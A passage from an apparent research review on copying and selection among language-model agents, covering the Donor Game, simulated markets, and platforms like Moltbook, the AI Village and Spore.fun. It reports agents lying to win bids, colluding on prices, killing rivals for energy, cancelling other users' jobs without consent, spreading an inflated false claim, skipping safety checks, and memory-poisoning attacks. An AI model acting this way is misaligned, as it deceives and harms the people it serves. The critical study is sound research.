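Copying won the tournament because agents used the best behaviour they knew, which filtered out the bad ones for anyone watching. With the tournament's distribution of payoffs, the better of two random behaviours has on average 1.5 times the payoff of a single random one, and the best of four has about twice the payoff. Copiers did poorly when the researchers removed this filter. When they changed the strategy discountmachine so that it innovated instead of observing, it came last among the ten finalists.

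Successful strategies also spent little time learning and did most of it when payoffs fell, which suggested that the environment had changed. The top two entries gave less weight to old information. Suppose a behaviour yielded 10 units five rounds ago, the average behaviour yields 2, and each payoff has a 10 per cent chance of changing per round. The chance that the behaviour's payoff hasn't changed is 0.9⁵, or 59 per cent, so their formula gives an expected payoff of 0.59 × 10 + 0.41 × 2, or about 6.7 units.

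The strategies that did best in competition with others tended to produce the lowest average payoffs when every agent in a population used the same one. *Why Copy Others?* calls this a parasitic effect, in which heavy copiers invade populations that also innovate and may leave everyone with less.

Copying errors partly made up for the missing innovation, because an agent that copied wrongly sometimes picked up a behaviour that no agent was using. A follow-up paper, *How copying affects the amount, evenness and persistence of cultural knowledge* (Rendell, Boyd and colleagues, 2011), reports that without such errors, populations that copied more had lower average fitness. Discountmachine still won without copying errors, as long as other strategies innovated.

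The agents could not identify one another or communicate, so none could deliberately mislead a copier. Among AI agents, the filter would work only if each agent shows others what it has found to be effective.

### People who learn from AI, and AI that learns from people

*Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds an AI system to a version of Rogers's model. At every step, the AI takes on the population's average level of knowledge, and people can learn from it without penalty. The population's knowledge settles at 0.58 on the model's scale, the same level as when everyone learns alone.

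Blocking the AI whenever people would do better on their own made them rely on it much less, but did not change how much the population knew. The population knew more when people checked the AI's output, rejected bad answers and then investigated for themselves, although this helped less when the world changed very quickly.

Collins and colleagues also let the AI investigate the world directly, as a system does when it tests code against a compiler. If the AI could do this easily and reliably, the population's knowledge improved substantially. If it often reached wrong conclusions, the population could end up knowing less, unless people checked its work. The paradox therefore applies most directly to systems that only pass on what people already know.

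In another version, each use of the AI reduced a person's success at learning on their own by 10 per cent, so ten uses left them with about 35 per cent of their original ability. Knowledge then settled below the level that checking had reached without this loss. It stayed high if people could also learn from one another, even when that took more effort, because they gradually relied on the AI less.

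*When Should We Orchestrate Multiple Agents?* (2025) reports that the paradox also disappeared in simulation when an orchestrator chose which agent each learner should learn from. The orchestrator does the selecting that Rogers left out, so the result depends on how well it can judge the agents. Neither paper measured people, and the AI in Collins and colleagues' model is a single number, so their results are better treated as hypotheses than as forecasts.

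### The Donor Game

Rogers thought the model was probably a poor guide to social behaviour, because the success of a social behaviour usually depends on what others are doing. *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents* (Vallinder and Hughes, 2024) studied such behaviour in populations of language models.

Twelve agents running the same model start with 10 units each. In each of 12 rounds they form random pairs. One member of each pair may give up some of its units, and the other receives twice that amount. No two agents meet twice, so a donor benefits from giving only if other agents reward it. To make this possible, the donor learns what share the recipient gave in the previous round, what the recipient of that gift had given in the round before, and so on for up to three steps.

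Each agent writes its strategy in one sentence before the game. The six richest agents survive, and six new ones read the survivors' strategies and scores before writing their own. A run lasts ten generations.

Reputation can protect cooperation against free-riders if donors help only those who have helped others and *qb* > *c*, where *q* is the chance of knowing the recipient's reputation, *b* is the benefit to the recipient and *c* is the cost to the donor. The condition has the same form as Hamilton's rule. Since the benefit here is twice the cost, *q* would have to be above one half.

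When nobody defects, an agent that gives to everybody does just as well as one that refuses defectors. If agents that give to everybody become common, defectors can exploit them. Cooperation therefore lasts only if donors can refuse defectors without being mistaken for defectors themselves. To tell the two apart, a donor has to know whom the recipient refused.

| Model | Average resources over the generations | Change in share donated per generation, best run | Encounters with punishment, when allowed |
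|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Rose | +4.35% | 0.06% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No reliable rise | +1.23% | 14.29% |
| GPT-4o | Fell slightly | −1.65% | 1.65% |

Even with Claude, cooperation rose sharply in only three of five runs. In those runs, first-generation agents gave away 50 to 54 per cent of their resources on average, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two. Vallinder and Hughes suspect that a population is bound to end in mutual defection if its initial giving falls below some threshold, but five runs are too few to establish this.

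When donors could give up some of their own units to destroy twice as many of a recipient's, Claude's populations ended up with more units and Gemini's with fewer, because Gemini's agents punished so often. Claude's agents hardly ever punished, so their gain must have come from the threat of punishment or from chance differences between runs. Showing donors only one step of the record weakened cooperation in Claude's populations.

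It is unclear how much selection contributed to these results. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose strategies they had read, and new GPT-4o agents were less generous. Donations could therefore have risen or fallen just because each model tends to make strategies more generous, or less, when it rewrites them. Vallinder and Hughes acknowledge that they cannot rule this out. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) addresses the problem in its own experiment with a neutral condition, in which strategies are passed on without selection, as in the neutral shadow used in studies of digital organisms.

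Newer models have replaced all three, so the ranking is of historical interest, but the finding that the same rules led to opposite outcomes with different models still matters. Each population contained only one model, so the experiment does not show whether a less cooperative model could exploit a more cooperative one.

### Larger groups and other games

*Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents* (Willis and Leibo, 2026) is the most discouraging follow-up. Three newer models wrote strategies in words and then translated them into code, which made it practical to simulate hundreds of agents. Some strategies were selfish and others favoured the collective. When agents copied whichever strategies earned more, larger groups ended up mostly selfish and poor.

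A likely reason is that contributors recover less of what they give in a larger group. If contributions are doubled and split equally, a contributor gets back half of each unit they give in a group of four, but only a tenth in a group of 20. Free-riders then out-earn contributors by a wider margin, so agents that copy successful agents copy the free-riders.

Punishment may reduce free-riding among such agents. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), agents split a restaurant bill equally, which tempts everyone to order the expensive dish. An agent compared its result with another's, and the better the other had done, the more likely the agent was to copy it. With explicit punishment costs, the agents moved towards cooperation, but the paper describes its results as preliminary and dependent on chance in the copying rule. *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?* (Bhandary,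 Carucci and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gupta and colleagues (2026) also saw cooperative norms emerge, among agents that shared a resource and adapted to social feedback without knowing the payoffs.

These experiments differ in their games, models and copying rules, so their results do not really contradict one another. Willis and Leibo's agents copied others based on earnings, while Gupta and colleagues' agents responded to approval and punishment. Copying based on earnings alone gives free-riders an advantage wherever others cannot exclude or punish them.

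### How copied behaviour differs from inherited code

Mutations in digital organisms are random, whereas a new agent in the Donor Game reads several strategies with their scores and tries to write a better one. A language model can rewrite a whole strategy at once, so it can make leaps that mutation rarely makes. But its changes can also be biased, as the generosity of Claude's new agents suggests, and a behaviour may then spread because models tend to write it, whether or not it succeeds.

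Copied behaviour also passes between unrelated agents, so it may spread even if its carriers do badly, provided that others copy it before the carriers fail. Vostinar's symbionts were in a similar position when they spread only by infection. A gene that Avida's organisms pass only to their offspring, however, cannot spread if it ruins its carriers. The Donor Game largely prevented unsuccessful strategies from spreading by letting only the richest half of its agents pass theirs on. Agents that copy whatever is popular, or whatever appears most often in a shared memory, lack this protection.

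Finally, copying can spread a behaviour within a single generation. Vallinder and Hughes allowed it only between generations, which they admit is an idealisation. If every agent with a new trick passed it to one other agent per round, a single discovery would reach more than a thousand agents in ten rounds. A defence could spread just as fast, but agents that copy only what earns more have no reason to adopt a costly defence until the exploit is common enough to hurt them.

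## Language-model agents in simulated markets and ecologies

Experiments after the Donor Game have given language-model agents more of the conditions that digital organisms face, such as energy that runs out or a market that removes the losers. Four of these experiments come closest to an artificial life ecosystem.

In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (Masumori and Ikegami, 2025), agents gather energy and can share, attack and reproduce. In *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market*, agents sell answers to arithmetic problems and can go bankrupt. Agents bid against each other for contracts in *Evolving Deception* (Ying, Dai and colleagues, 2026) and set prices in *Prompt Optimization Enables Stable Algorithmic Collusion in LLM Agents* (Tian, 2026).

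| Experiment | What varies | What passes on | Who selects | Agents and rounds | Models |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Position, energy and recent memory | No traits or instructions specific to the parent | Hunger and attacks remove agents | Up to 60 agents for 1,000 steps; two agents in the scarcity test | Eight, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* | Each agent's instructions | A rewritten copy of a profitable agent's instructions | Bankruptcy removes agents; the most profitable supply the copies | 20 agents, 25 rounds, ten runs per condition | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
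| Ying and colleagues | Each agent's strategy | The agent's own revised instructions | Nobody; the agent revises after seeing the result | Two bidders, 50 scenarios, one revision | Six, including GPT-5 and Qwen3 Max |
| Tian | Advice that both sellers receive | The latest version of the advice | Nobody; a language model revises it | Two sellers, four markets of 30 periods, three rounds of revision | GPT-5.2 |

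Only the arithmetic market combines variation, inheritance and selection in a population.

### Fighting over energy

Masumori and Ikegami modelled their world on Sugarscape, a 1996 simulation in which agents with simple rules compete for food. Their agents live on a grid of 30 by 30 cells. An agent uses 2 units of energy to move and 1 to stay still. It gains 50 units when it reaches an energy source, uses 150 to reproduce, and dies if it runs out. The agents' instructions describe these rules but set no goal.

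In a version of the simulation without sharing or attacks, GPT-4o-mini agents reproduced without being told to, and their population grew exponentially over 200 steps. Longer runs allowed sharing and attacks and capped the population at 60. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash agents sometimes attacked others, while GPT-4.1-mini agents mostly looked after themselves and reproduced.

In the scarcity test, two agents started side by side with 20 units of energy each and no energy source anywhere. An attacker killed its neighbour and took its remaining energy, which was enough for at most 20 more steps of standing still. GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials and the two Gemini models in 50 per cent, while the other five models never attacked. Claude 3.5 Haiku shared its energy in 83 per cent of trials.

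All the percentages are multiples of one sixth, which fits six trials per model, so GPT-4o probably attacked in five of them. Masumori and Ikegami associate aggression with larger and stronger models, but GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked in this test.

The simulated world resembles an artificial life ecosystem but lacks heritable differences, because parents and offspring ran on the same model with the same instructions. An aggressive agent might leave more offspring, but they would be no more aggressive than anyone else's, so selection could not have produced the attacks. The tendency to attack must have come from the model and its instructions. Masumori and Ikegami suggest that models absorb reasoning about survival in training because human writing is full of it.

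### A market that paid for wrong answers

In each round of the arithmetic market, every agent had to solve the same problem, such as multiplying two pairs of five-digit numbers and subtracting one product from the other. Agents started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for any answer. In one version of the market, they paid a fine of 500 for each wrong answer. In the other, they paid 1 unit for every token (a word or part of a word) they wrote, but nothing for errors.

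When an agent went bankrupt, the system picked one of the five most profitable survivors at random, and Claude rewrote that survivor's instructions "with variation" for a replacement. Neither the agents nor Claude had access to the payment rule. The agents also had no memory and received no feedback on their results.

A third, neutral condition had no payments. It removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents.

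| Condition | Accuracy, first to last round | Tokens per answer, first to last round |
|---|---|---|
| Fine for errors | 37% to 94% | 312 to 443 |
| Charge per token | 37% to 10% | 309 to 160 |
| No selection | 38% to 67% | 310 to 383 |

Accuracy collapsed in the second market even though nobody rewarded wrong answers. An agent that earned 100 units and wrote 309 tokens each round lost 209 units a round, so it went bankrupt in its fifth round. Agents that skipped writing out their reasoning lasted longer, but their answers got worse as a result. Late instructions in this market included "Silence is mandatory" and "Do not write a single word". In eight of the ten runs, every agent in the final population descended from a single founder.

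Rewriting alone probably did not cause the collapse, because accuracy tended to rise in the runs without selection, although the rise was not statistically significant over ten runs. The result in the first market is less clear. Final accuracy there was significantly higher than in the runs without selection, but some of the increase may have come from Claude's tendency to write more elaborate instructions. The longer answers in that market cannot be attributed to selection, because they were not significantly longer than those in the runs without selection.

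Agents that took payment for useless answers exploited the buyer, much as cheaters exploit cooperators. They could do this because payment did not depend on whether the answer was right. The researchers chose that rule, but similar conditions exist outside the simulation. Many AI services charge by the token, and customers cannot always check what they receive. Where customers do check, wrong answers would presumably stop earning money.

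The agents in this market never dealt with one another, so the study offers no evidence on parasites, mimics or arms races. It also tested only one model on one kind of task, for which accuracy was already known to depend on writing out the steps.

### Revising instructions to win

Agents interacted in the bidding and pricing experiments, but different versions of the instructions did not compete in a population. A single version changed after the results came in.

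In the bidding experiment, each agent had a private profile giving its true costs and abilities. One client wanted an online shop within 14 days for at most $5,000. The first bidder needed 21 days and the second needed $6,500, so neither could truthfully promise what the client wanted. GPT-4o played the client and also audited the bidders by comparing each one's statements with its profile. After a session, the bidder learned the outcome, reflected on it and rewrote its own instructions once.

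The figures below are for agents that had no explicit permission to lie. The ranges cover the six models.

| Measure | Before the revision | After the revision |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with at least one false claim | 84–94% | 90–98% |
| Turns that contained a false claim | 36–64% | 48–78% |
| Contracts won | 2–10% | 20–48% |

Ying and colleagues conclude that deception emerges as an evolutionarily stable strategy, meaning that once it is common, rare alternatives cannot displace it. Their experiment had no population for a rare honest bidder to invade, so it did not test this. Nearly all sessions already contained a lie before the revision, so the experiment is better evidence that revising made lies more frequent than that it introduced them.

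The improvement in contracts won is also hard to interpret. The client was instructed to name one of the two bidders as the winner. But in the sessions without revision where each bidder made a single pitch, bidders in each position won at most 12 per cent of the time, which leaves most of the contracts unaccounted for.

In another version, the researchers advised three of the models to win without lying. Gemini then won every contract, and false claims appeared in only about 40 per cent of turns. But Gemini and Kimi made more than five false claims per session, compared with fewer than four when they revised freely. Ying and colleagues interpret the higher number as the extra persuasion that honesty requires, but they define the measure as a count of deceptive claims. These agents also had explicit permission to lie. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of how honest bidders would do.

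In Tian's experiment, two sellers could each see their own costs and sales and the other's prices, but they could not communicate. A language model read the records of each market and revised a page of general advice for both sellers. The model's task was to raise total profit, and Tian forbade it to mention specific prices or pass secret signals.

Even before they received any advice, the sellers charged more than the competitive level, at which neither could earn more by changing only its own price. After three rounds of revising the advice, total profit had not changed significantly, but each seller's profit was closer to the monopoly benchmark (p = 0.03). The revised advice was to keep a stable discount relative to the rival and to "ratchet" prices upward when the rival's rose. The pattern also appeared in four similar markets not used in the revisions.

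Here the sellers cooperate at the buyers' expense. Revising the advice made this exploitation steadier, but there is no evidence that it became more profitable overall. The design favoured coordination, because both sellers followed the same advice, which was written to raise their combined profit. Competing companies would not normally share instructions, though they might do so unknowingly if they bought the same pricing agent.

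### Exploitation without selection

Agents can harm one another's users even when the agents don't evolve and nobody revises their instructions. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) tested five models in 77 scenarios where several people shared a resource. They compared teams of agents, each serving one person, to a single coordinator serving everyone.

In one group of scenarios, between four and 16 researchers shared a computing budget overnight. One set of four researchers wanted 288 million tokens of work from a budget of 100 million. Agents could stop or shrink any job, including other users' jobs. Agents running on GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8 Max stopped or shrank other users' jobs without their consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run on average, compared with 0.59 times for Claude Sonnet 5. Claude Opus 5 agents never did so.

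An agent can free up budget for its own user by stopping someone else's job, so this can be exploitation even though no agent gains offspring or imitators. But runs with such interference usually completed more valuable work than runs of the same scenario without it, probably because some agent had to cut jobs when the budget covered only a fraction of them. Opus 5 teams completed 30 per cent of the best achievable value, while an Opus 5 coordinator completed 64 per cent.

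Much of what the teams lost was unrelated to exploitation. As Sonnet 5 teams grew from four agents to 16, the share of agents that did anything fell from 66 to 10 per cent. In a simulated clinic, urgent patients could get an appointment only if an agent moved a routine one. When Opus 5 agents failed to book an urgent patient in time, they had usually offered a later day instead. Stricter booking instructions raised their success rate from 70.5 to 95.3 per cent, above the coordinator's 84.3 per cent.

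Agents sometimes appeared to disregard others because a request had not reached their working context in time. In a third group of scenarios, personal assistants arranged a shared meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as ordering only a side dish. In 65 to 77 per cent of team runs, depending on the model, an agent made a change that went against the request. The agent that placed the order had almost always been sent the request, but had it in its working context in only 47 to 67 per cent of cases.

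Paliskara and colleagues then reran failed cases with a check that blocked the order until the agent had read its messages. Opus 5 teams honoured the request in 73 per cent of these reruns, compared with 46 per cent without the check. For Sonnet 5, the figures were 62 and 30 per cent. False claims about other people appeared in more than half of the Claude teams' runs. A language model assessed both these claims and consent, but nobody compared its judgments with human ones.

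Bhandary and colleagues also found apparent deception without selection. They had 20 GPT-5 mini agents manage industries and armies for up to 40 turns and announce whom they would attack next. Some announcements were false even when the agents had no explicit permission to lie. But the measure compares an announcement with a later action, so it may count an agent that changed its plans as a liar.

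### When nobody checks the whole system

Agents in a team can do harm even when they share a goal. In *Aligning AI Teams*, Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues (2026) compared a single agent with a team of a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same Claude model. They did this for five models, running each arrangement about 30 times per model.

In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost per patient to $1,000 or less, but the data made it impossible to do both. Teams running on Mythos Preview, the most capable of the five models, had a catch rate 59 percentage points lower than the single agent's. The gap was about 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 1 point for Sonnet 4.6.

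Mythos Preview's position was reversed in a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation. It had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A model's results in one team task are therefore a poor guide to its results in another.

Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, in which each member of a group leaves a problem to the others. Teams were less likely to test the finished sepsis program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. In a statistical analysis, these behaviours accounted for 84 per cent of the average gap. The link was weaker in the news task, where the behaviours consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7. The language model that labelled the behaviours had to support its labels with quotations, but it also had access to each run's outcome, which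 could still have influenced the labels.

The best evidence comes from changing how the teams were organised. The most reliable remedy was to give one programmer authority over the safety of the whole system and have the manager write a safety specification. This made the teams as safe as the single agent in the sepsis task, and nearly as safe for most models in the news task. Group chats and reviews of one another's work did not reliably help.

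This resembles the free-riding in Rogers's model. But Rogers's copiers spread because they avoid the effort of learning, whereas these programmers had no score of their own and gained nothing by skipping the check. They mostly kept to the parts the manager had assigned them. Punishing free-riders would not address the cause, because nobody had been assigned the missing checks.

### Payoffs or familiar stories

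Language models are trained on many stories about starving rivals and dishonest salespeople. An agent might therefore attack or lie because that is what usually happens next in such a story. If so, the behaviour could disappear when the wording of the prompt changes, or persist where it brings no advantage.

Masumori and Ikegami's results support this objection. When they added the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game", GPT-4o's attack rate in the scarcity test fell from 83 to 17 per cent. They take this as a sign that the original attacks reflected genuine survival instincts. But the added sentence changed neither the energy an attack would bring nor the risk of dying, so the result fits the objection at least as well.

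With six trials of each kind, a gap this large would arise by chance about 8 per cent of the time if the sentence made no difference. Gemini 2.5 Pro attacked in half the trials with or without the sentence. Early checks that replaced "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" gave similar results, but those versions kept the story of a struggle for survival.

Other studies have varied the story around a game while keeping the payoffs fixed. *Same Game, Different Story* (2026) estimates that presenting a game as sharing between friends rather than as business raises cooperation by about 31 percentage points. The estimate covers three models and four games, and was reconstructed from published results, not from new runs.

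Even the layout of a prompt can affect how agents behave. In *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave agents in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma the same description of their character as prose, a list or a table. The format changed GPT-5.2's cooperation rate by up to 76 points, but another model's by only 1 point. Because the content of the description stayed the same, this sensitivity does not prove that a model is acting out a story, but it does show that a result obtained with one wording may not hold with another.

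Rewording a game can reduce the influence of its story without removing it. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) pairs a standard Prisoner's Dilemma with a version in which "Defect" is reworded as exploiting the other person for personal gain. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* (2026) instead calls the two actions GREEN and BROWN, so that models are less likely to recognise the game. A model may still recognise it from the payoffs and repeat the usual answer.

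Changing a game's payoffs is a stronger test of whether a model follows the payoffs or a familiar script. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) first gives familiar games a new cover story but keeps their payoffs, then changes the payoffs so that the well-known choice is no longer the best one. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, for example, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other player does. A model counts as following the payoffs if at least 70 per cent of its decisions fit the new payoffs, and as following the script if 30 per cent or fewer do.

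To test whether an agent is following the payoffs or a script, an experiment has to change the payoffs enough to change which choice is best. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) multiplies every payoff by the same number, which shows whether larger stakes change a model's behaviour. But the best choice stays the same, so an agent that behaves the same way at every scale could be following either the payoffs or a script.

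Researchers can also hide the payoffs from the agents. *When Identity Overrides Incentives* (2026) gives agents roles such as industrialist and environmental activist, then compares those that see a full table of payoffs with those that must infer the incentives from a description. If both groups behave alike, the table probably had little influence, although the agents without it might have inferred the payoffs correctly.

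The table below sets out what each kind of test would show in the simplest case.

| Change to the experiment | If payoffs drive the behaviour | If a familiar story drives it |
|---|---|---|
| New story, same payoffs | The behaviour stays | The behaviour changes |
| Same story, new payoffs | The behaviour changes | The behaviour stays |
| Payoffs removed altogether | The behaviour fades | The behaviour stays |
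| Copying continues without selection | The trend disappears | The trend may continue, if models tend to write that way |

The arithmetic market passes the most demanding of these tests. Its agents could not have been playing the role of a careless contractor cutting costs, because they knew nothing about the costs. The same starting instructions led to opposite results under two payment rules, and accuracy did not collapse when there was no selection. The payoffs shaped this population by determining which agents' instructions survived, without any agent reasoning about the payoffs.

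The bidding experiment needs similar controls. The client could choose its contractor at random, which would remove the advantage of lying, and bidders could revise their instructions without learning whether they had won. If lies still became just as frequent, competition would not explain the increase. The control for the shared computing budget could be a budget large enough for every job. If agents still stopped other people's jobs, they would not be responding to scarcity.

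Selection can act on a behaviour even if it began as imitation. A model might first lie to a client because salespeople in its training data do, but if lying wins contracts and other agents copy the winners' instructions, lying will spread for the same reason that a parasite's code spreads in Tierra.

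## Agents in open use: shared platforms, spreading personas and imitated tools

In the simulated markets and ecologies, researchers set the payoffs and recorded what every agent did. Outside laboratories nobody controls the conditions, and it is often hard to tell an agent's behaviour from that of the person who runs it.

Four cases are documented well enough to compare. Moltbook is a social network for AI agents, and the AI Village is a long-running public project in which agents share a group chat. On Spore.fun, agents had to earn money to persist and reproduce. The fourth case is a family of chatbot personas that led users to spread them. The table shows how far each case met the conditions for evolution.

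| Case | Copying | Variation | Inheritance | Selection | Who chose what spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moltbook | Mostly of spam and templates | Yes | No lasting change in agents shown | By votes and by which agents stayed | Largely the people who set up and prompted the agents |
| AI Village | Of claims made by other agents | Some claims grew as agents repeated them | Through memory files | Not measured | The agents |
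| Spore.fun | Of a parent's settings | Random changes and votes by investors | Yes | By market price | Mostly human traders |
| Personas | Of prompts and messages that users posted | Likely | Likely for the text, unclear for the persona | Not measured | Users, chatbots and the companies that changed the models |

### Moltbook and the people behind its agents

Moltbook opened in January 2026 as a Reddit-like forum for AI agents only. The agents ran on OpenClaw, open-source software that wakes an agent every few hours to browse and decide whether to post. *Collective Behavior of AI Agents* (2026) analyses more than 4 million posts and 19 million comments from about 185,000 active agents. Meta acquired the platform in March, according to a Reuters report that *Form Without Function* (2026) cites.

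In Moltbook's first days, agents appeared to found a religion, invent a private language and declare humanity obsolete. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) examined whether agents had started these trends on their own. An agent that follows its OpenClaw schedule posts at fairly regular intervals, but a person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore measured how irregularly each agent posted by dividing the standard deviation of the gaps between its posts by the average gap. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give a score of about 0.2, while gaps of 0.5, 1, 10 and 0.5 hours give about 1.3.

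Li classed 15.3 per cent of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts as autonomous (scores below 0.5) and 54.8 per cent as human-influenced (scores above 1). None of the six viral trends that Li traced began with a clearly autonomous agent.

Irregular posting can have other causes, such as an unreliable server, and the scores were unrelated to two other possible signs of human involvement. The best evidence linking irregular posting to human involvement comes from a security breach that took Moltbook offline for about 44 hours and forced owners to log their agents in again. Irregular posters made up 87.7 per cent of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the site returned, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. This suggests that irregular posters had attentive owners, though not that the owners dictated their posts.

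*When AI Agents Teach Each Other* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2026) estimates that only 15 to 20 per cent of active posters had some human steering, though the true share is uncertain. *When Agents Talk* (2026) points out that even an agent that keeps to its schedule follows files in which a person has described its beliefs, personality and posting rules.

### What Moltbook's agents copied

The clearest example of copying on Moltbook was spam. An early study by Lin and colleagues, which Li cites, found that about a third of messages duplicated viral templates. Chen and colleagues discarded 58 per cent of the posts they collected as automated spam for creating cryptocurrency tokens. In Li's data, four accounts wrote 32 per cent of all comments, coordinating their timing to within a second. Their share of activity fell to 0.5 per cent after the platform intervened. Copying on this scale probably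 reflects what a few operators wanted to spread.

Agents also offered one another useful skills, security practices, memory designs and workflows, according to *When AI Agents Learn from Each Other* (2026). One post about a skill that turned emails into podcasts drew 74,000 comments. Chen and colleagues read 138 comments from five threads. In about 17 of them (12 per cent), the agent mentioned applying or saving what it had read, though an agent that writes "Saving this to my local learnings" may not have saved anything. Chen and colleagues claim only that the conversations resemble peer learning.

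Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested whether votes and commenting changed what agents posted. They took ten consecutive posts by an agent, picked out those with the most and the fewest votes, and compared both groups with the agent's next ten posts. If the agent had learned from the votes, its later posts should have moved closer in meaning to the successful ones and away from the unsuccessful ones. On average, they moved no more than when the researchers shuffled the votes at random. Commenting on another agent's post had no measurable effect either, since the commenting agent's next 20 posts were no closer to that post than its previous 20.

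These data covered only the platform's first weeks. Li, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Attraction, Not Adaptation*, followed 42 of its forums over 100 days. Posts became significantly more alike in 12 forums and less alike in eight. In the forums that became more uniform, agents active for at least ten weeks did not grow more similar to one another. Newcomers' first posts, however, already resembled the forum they had joined, with an average similarity of 0.47, compared with 0.34 for another forum picked at random. Agents that fitted in also stayed slightly longer, for 3.7 weeks compared with 3.4.

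The paper concludes that forums became distinctive by attracting and keeping suitable agents, without agents adapting. This is a weak form of selection, but no agent inherits anything from another. Imitation could also explain the evidence on newcomers, because an agent writes each post with the current thread in view and its first post may copy what it has just read. Such copying need not last beyond a single post.

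Both studies measure what posts are about, so they could miss an agent that installs a stranger's skill and keeps posting as before. Even so, the influence they measured on posts was close to zero, which counts against stronger descriptions of the platform. *Conversable Complexity* (Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues, 2026), for example, classes Moltbook and Spore.fun as "Artificial Life in the wild" and describes Moltbook's agents as influencing each other through repeated interaction.

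Moltbook's text may also have a longer-lasting effect if developers train new models on it. *The Moltbook Files* (2026) studies this possibility by training language models on posts from the platform's first 12 days. The developers, not the agents, would decide which text to pass on to new models.

### Claims that spread and records that nobody reads

Agents in the AI Village took up one another's claims. The Village began with four agents and had grown to 27 when Christine Kozobarich described it as an outside observer. The agents run for eight hours a day, with their own computers and memory files, and pursue shared goals such as raising money for charity. Kozobarich recounts in *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)* how a false claim grew during a project to reduce poverty.

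The agents had built a web tool for checking who qualifies for benefits, and they offered it to charities. One charity, Heifer International, sent a polite and probably automated rejection. The agents recorded this as evidence that the tool was useful and saved it to memory to include in all future messages. Eventually, they told people that Heifer's teams were using the tool to check more than 100 million people.

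The claim persisted and changed, so copying, inheritance and variation were present. It is less clear that selection favoured the exaggerated versions. They may have spread because they sounded persuasive, or the agents may have tended to exaggerate the claim whenever they rewrote it, as some models in the Donor Game tended to make strategies more generous.

The same agents rarely used the records that others left for them. They wrote guides for newcomers without pointing newcomers to them, and rediscovered lessons that were already in their documents. This is probably because each session's prompt includes recent chat and the agent's own memory, while the agent has to search for anything else. Information may therefore spread in such a group more because it reaches the prompt than because it is good.

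Kozobarich's first-hand account shows that false claims can spread between agents. It does not show how often they do, because it gives no counts and observers tend to remember the strangest incidents.

Agents can also share information in ways nobody planned. Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how agents passed discoveries to each other through a shared message board in the 2026 incident involving OpenAI agents and the AI company Hugging Face.

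Selection could also make text better at spreading between agents. *Mind Viruses* (2026) reports that, in laboratory work, text asking agents to copy it spread better after passing along a chain of agents in which only successful copies continued.

### Agents that had to earn their living

Spore.fun met all four conditions by design. Marvin Tong and the Phala Network, which rents out computing power, launched it in December 2024. *Spore in the Wild* (Hu and Rong, 2025) reports that each agent issued its own cryptocurrency token, promoted it on social media and paid for its computing from the proceeds. An agent whose token reached a total value of $500,000 could reproduce. One that failed to do so within a set time, such as 14 days, had to destroy itself. Offspring inherited the parent's settings with random changes, for example to how often they posted.

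The original agent had two children, Adam and Eve. Later generations had six, four and one members. On 18 May 2025, only the original agent was still alive, and its token was worth $1.1 million in total.

The agents reproduced with inherited variation, but there is no sign that they adapted. Every changed copy died, so no new trait became common. Fourteen agents are also too few to separate good settings from good luck, and the experiment had no counterpart to the neutral shadow used in studies of digital organisms. Luck probably mattered a great deal, because speculators rushed to buy the tokens of Adam and Eve almost as soon as they appeared, before either agent had much chance to show what it could do.

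People made many of the decisions in Spore.fun, although its motto was that only AI may create AI. Human traders helped set the prices that determined which agents reproduced. Token holders voted on the characteristics and purpose of an agent's children, according to *A hybrid marketplace of ideas* (2025). Spore.fun was therefore partly a breeder scenario, but no single breeder was in charge.

The most familiar dynamic was exploitation by outsiders. Traders and automated programs known as snipers watched the public accounts that paid for new tokens. When a parent launched a child's token, these traders and snipers immediately bought the initial supply, leaving little for other buyers. Like Tierra's parasites, they depended on a rule that let anyone read what others were doing.

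The first defence spread the money over seven possible launches and kept the one that snipers had affected least. This hurt ordinary buyers, who complained. A later version launched candidates in several stages, abandoned any with suspicious early buying, and announced the address only when demand looked genuine. Hu and Rong call this an arms race, and it took less than three months. But the defences were software patches, not mutations that spread because better-protected agents left more offspring, so the speed is better evidence of how fast programmers respond than of how fast agents evolve.

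The agents were also vulnerable because they stored every mention and reply they received, and these messages influenced what they wrote later. Hu and Rong report attacks that exploited this by poisoning an agent's memory.

The evidence is strongest for births, deaths and balances because a public blockchain records them. The explanations are less certain, since they rely partly on interviews with two of the developers.

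### Chatbot personas as parasites

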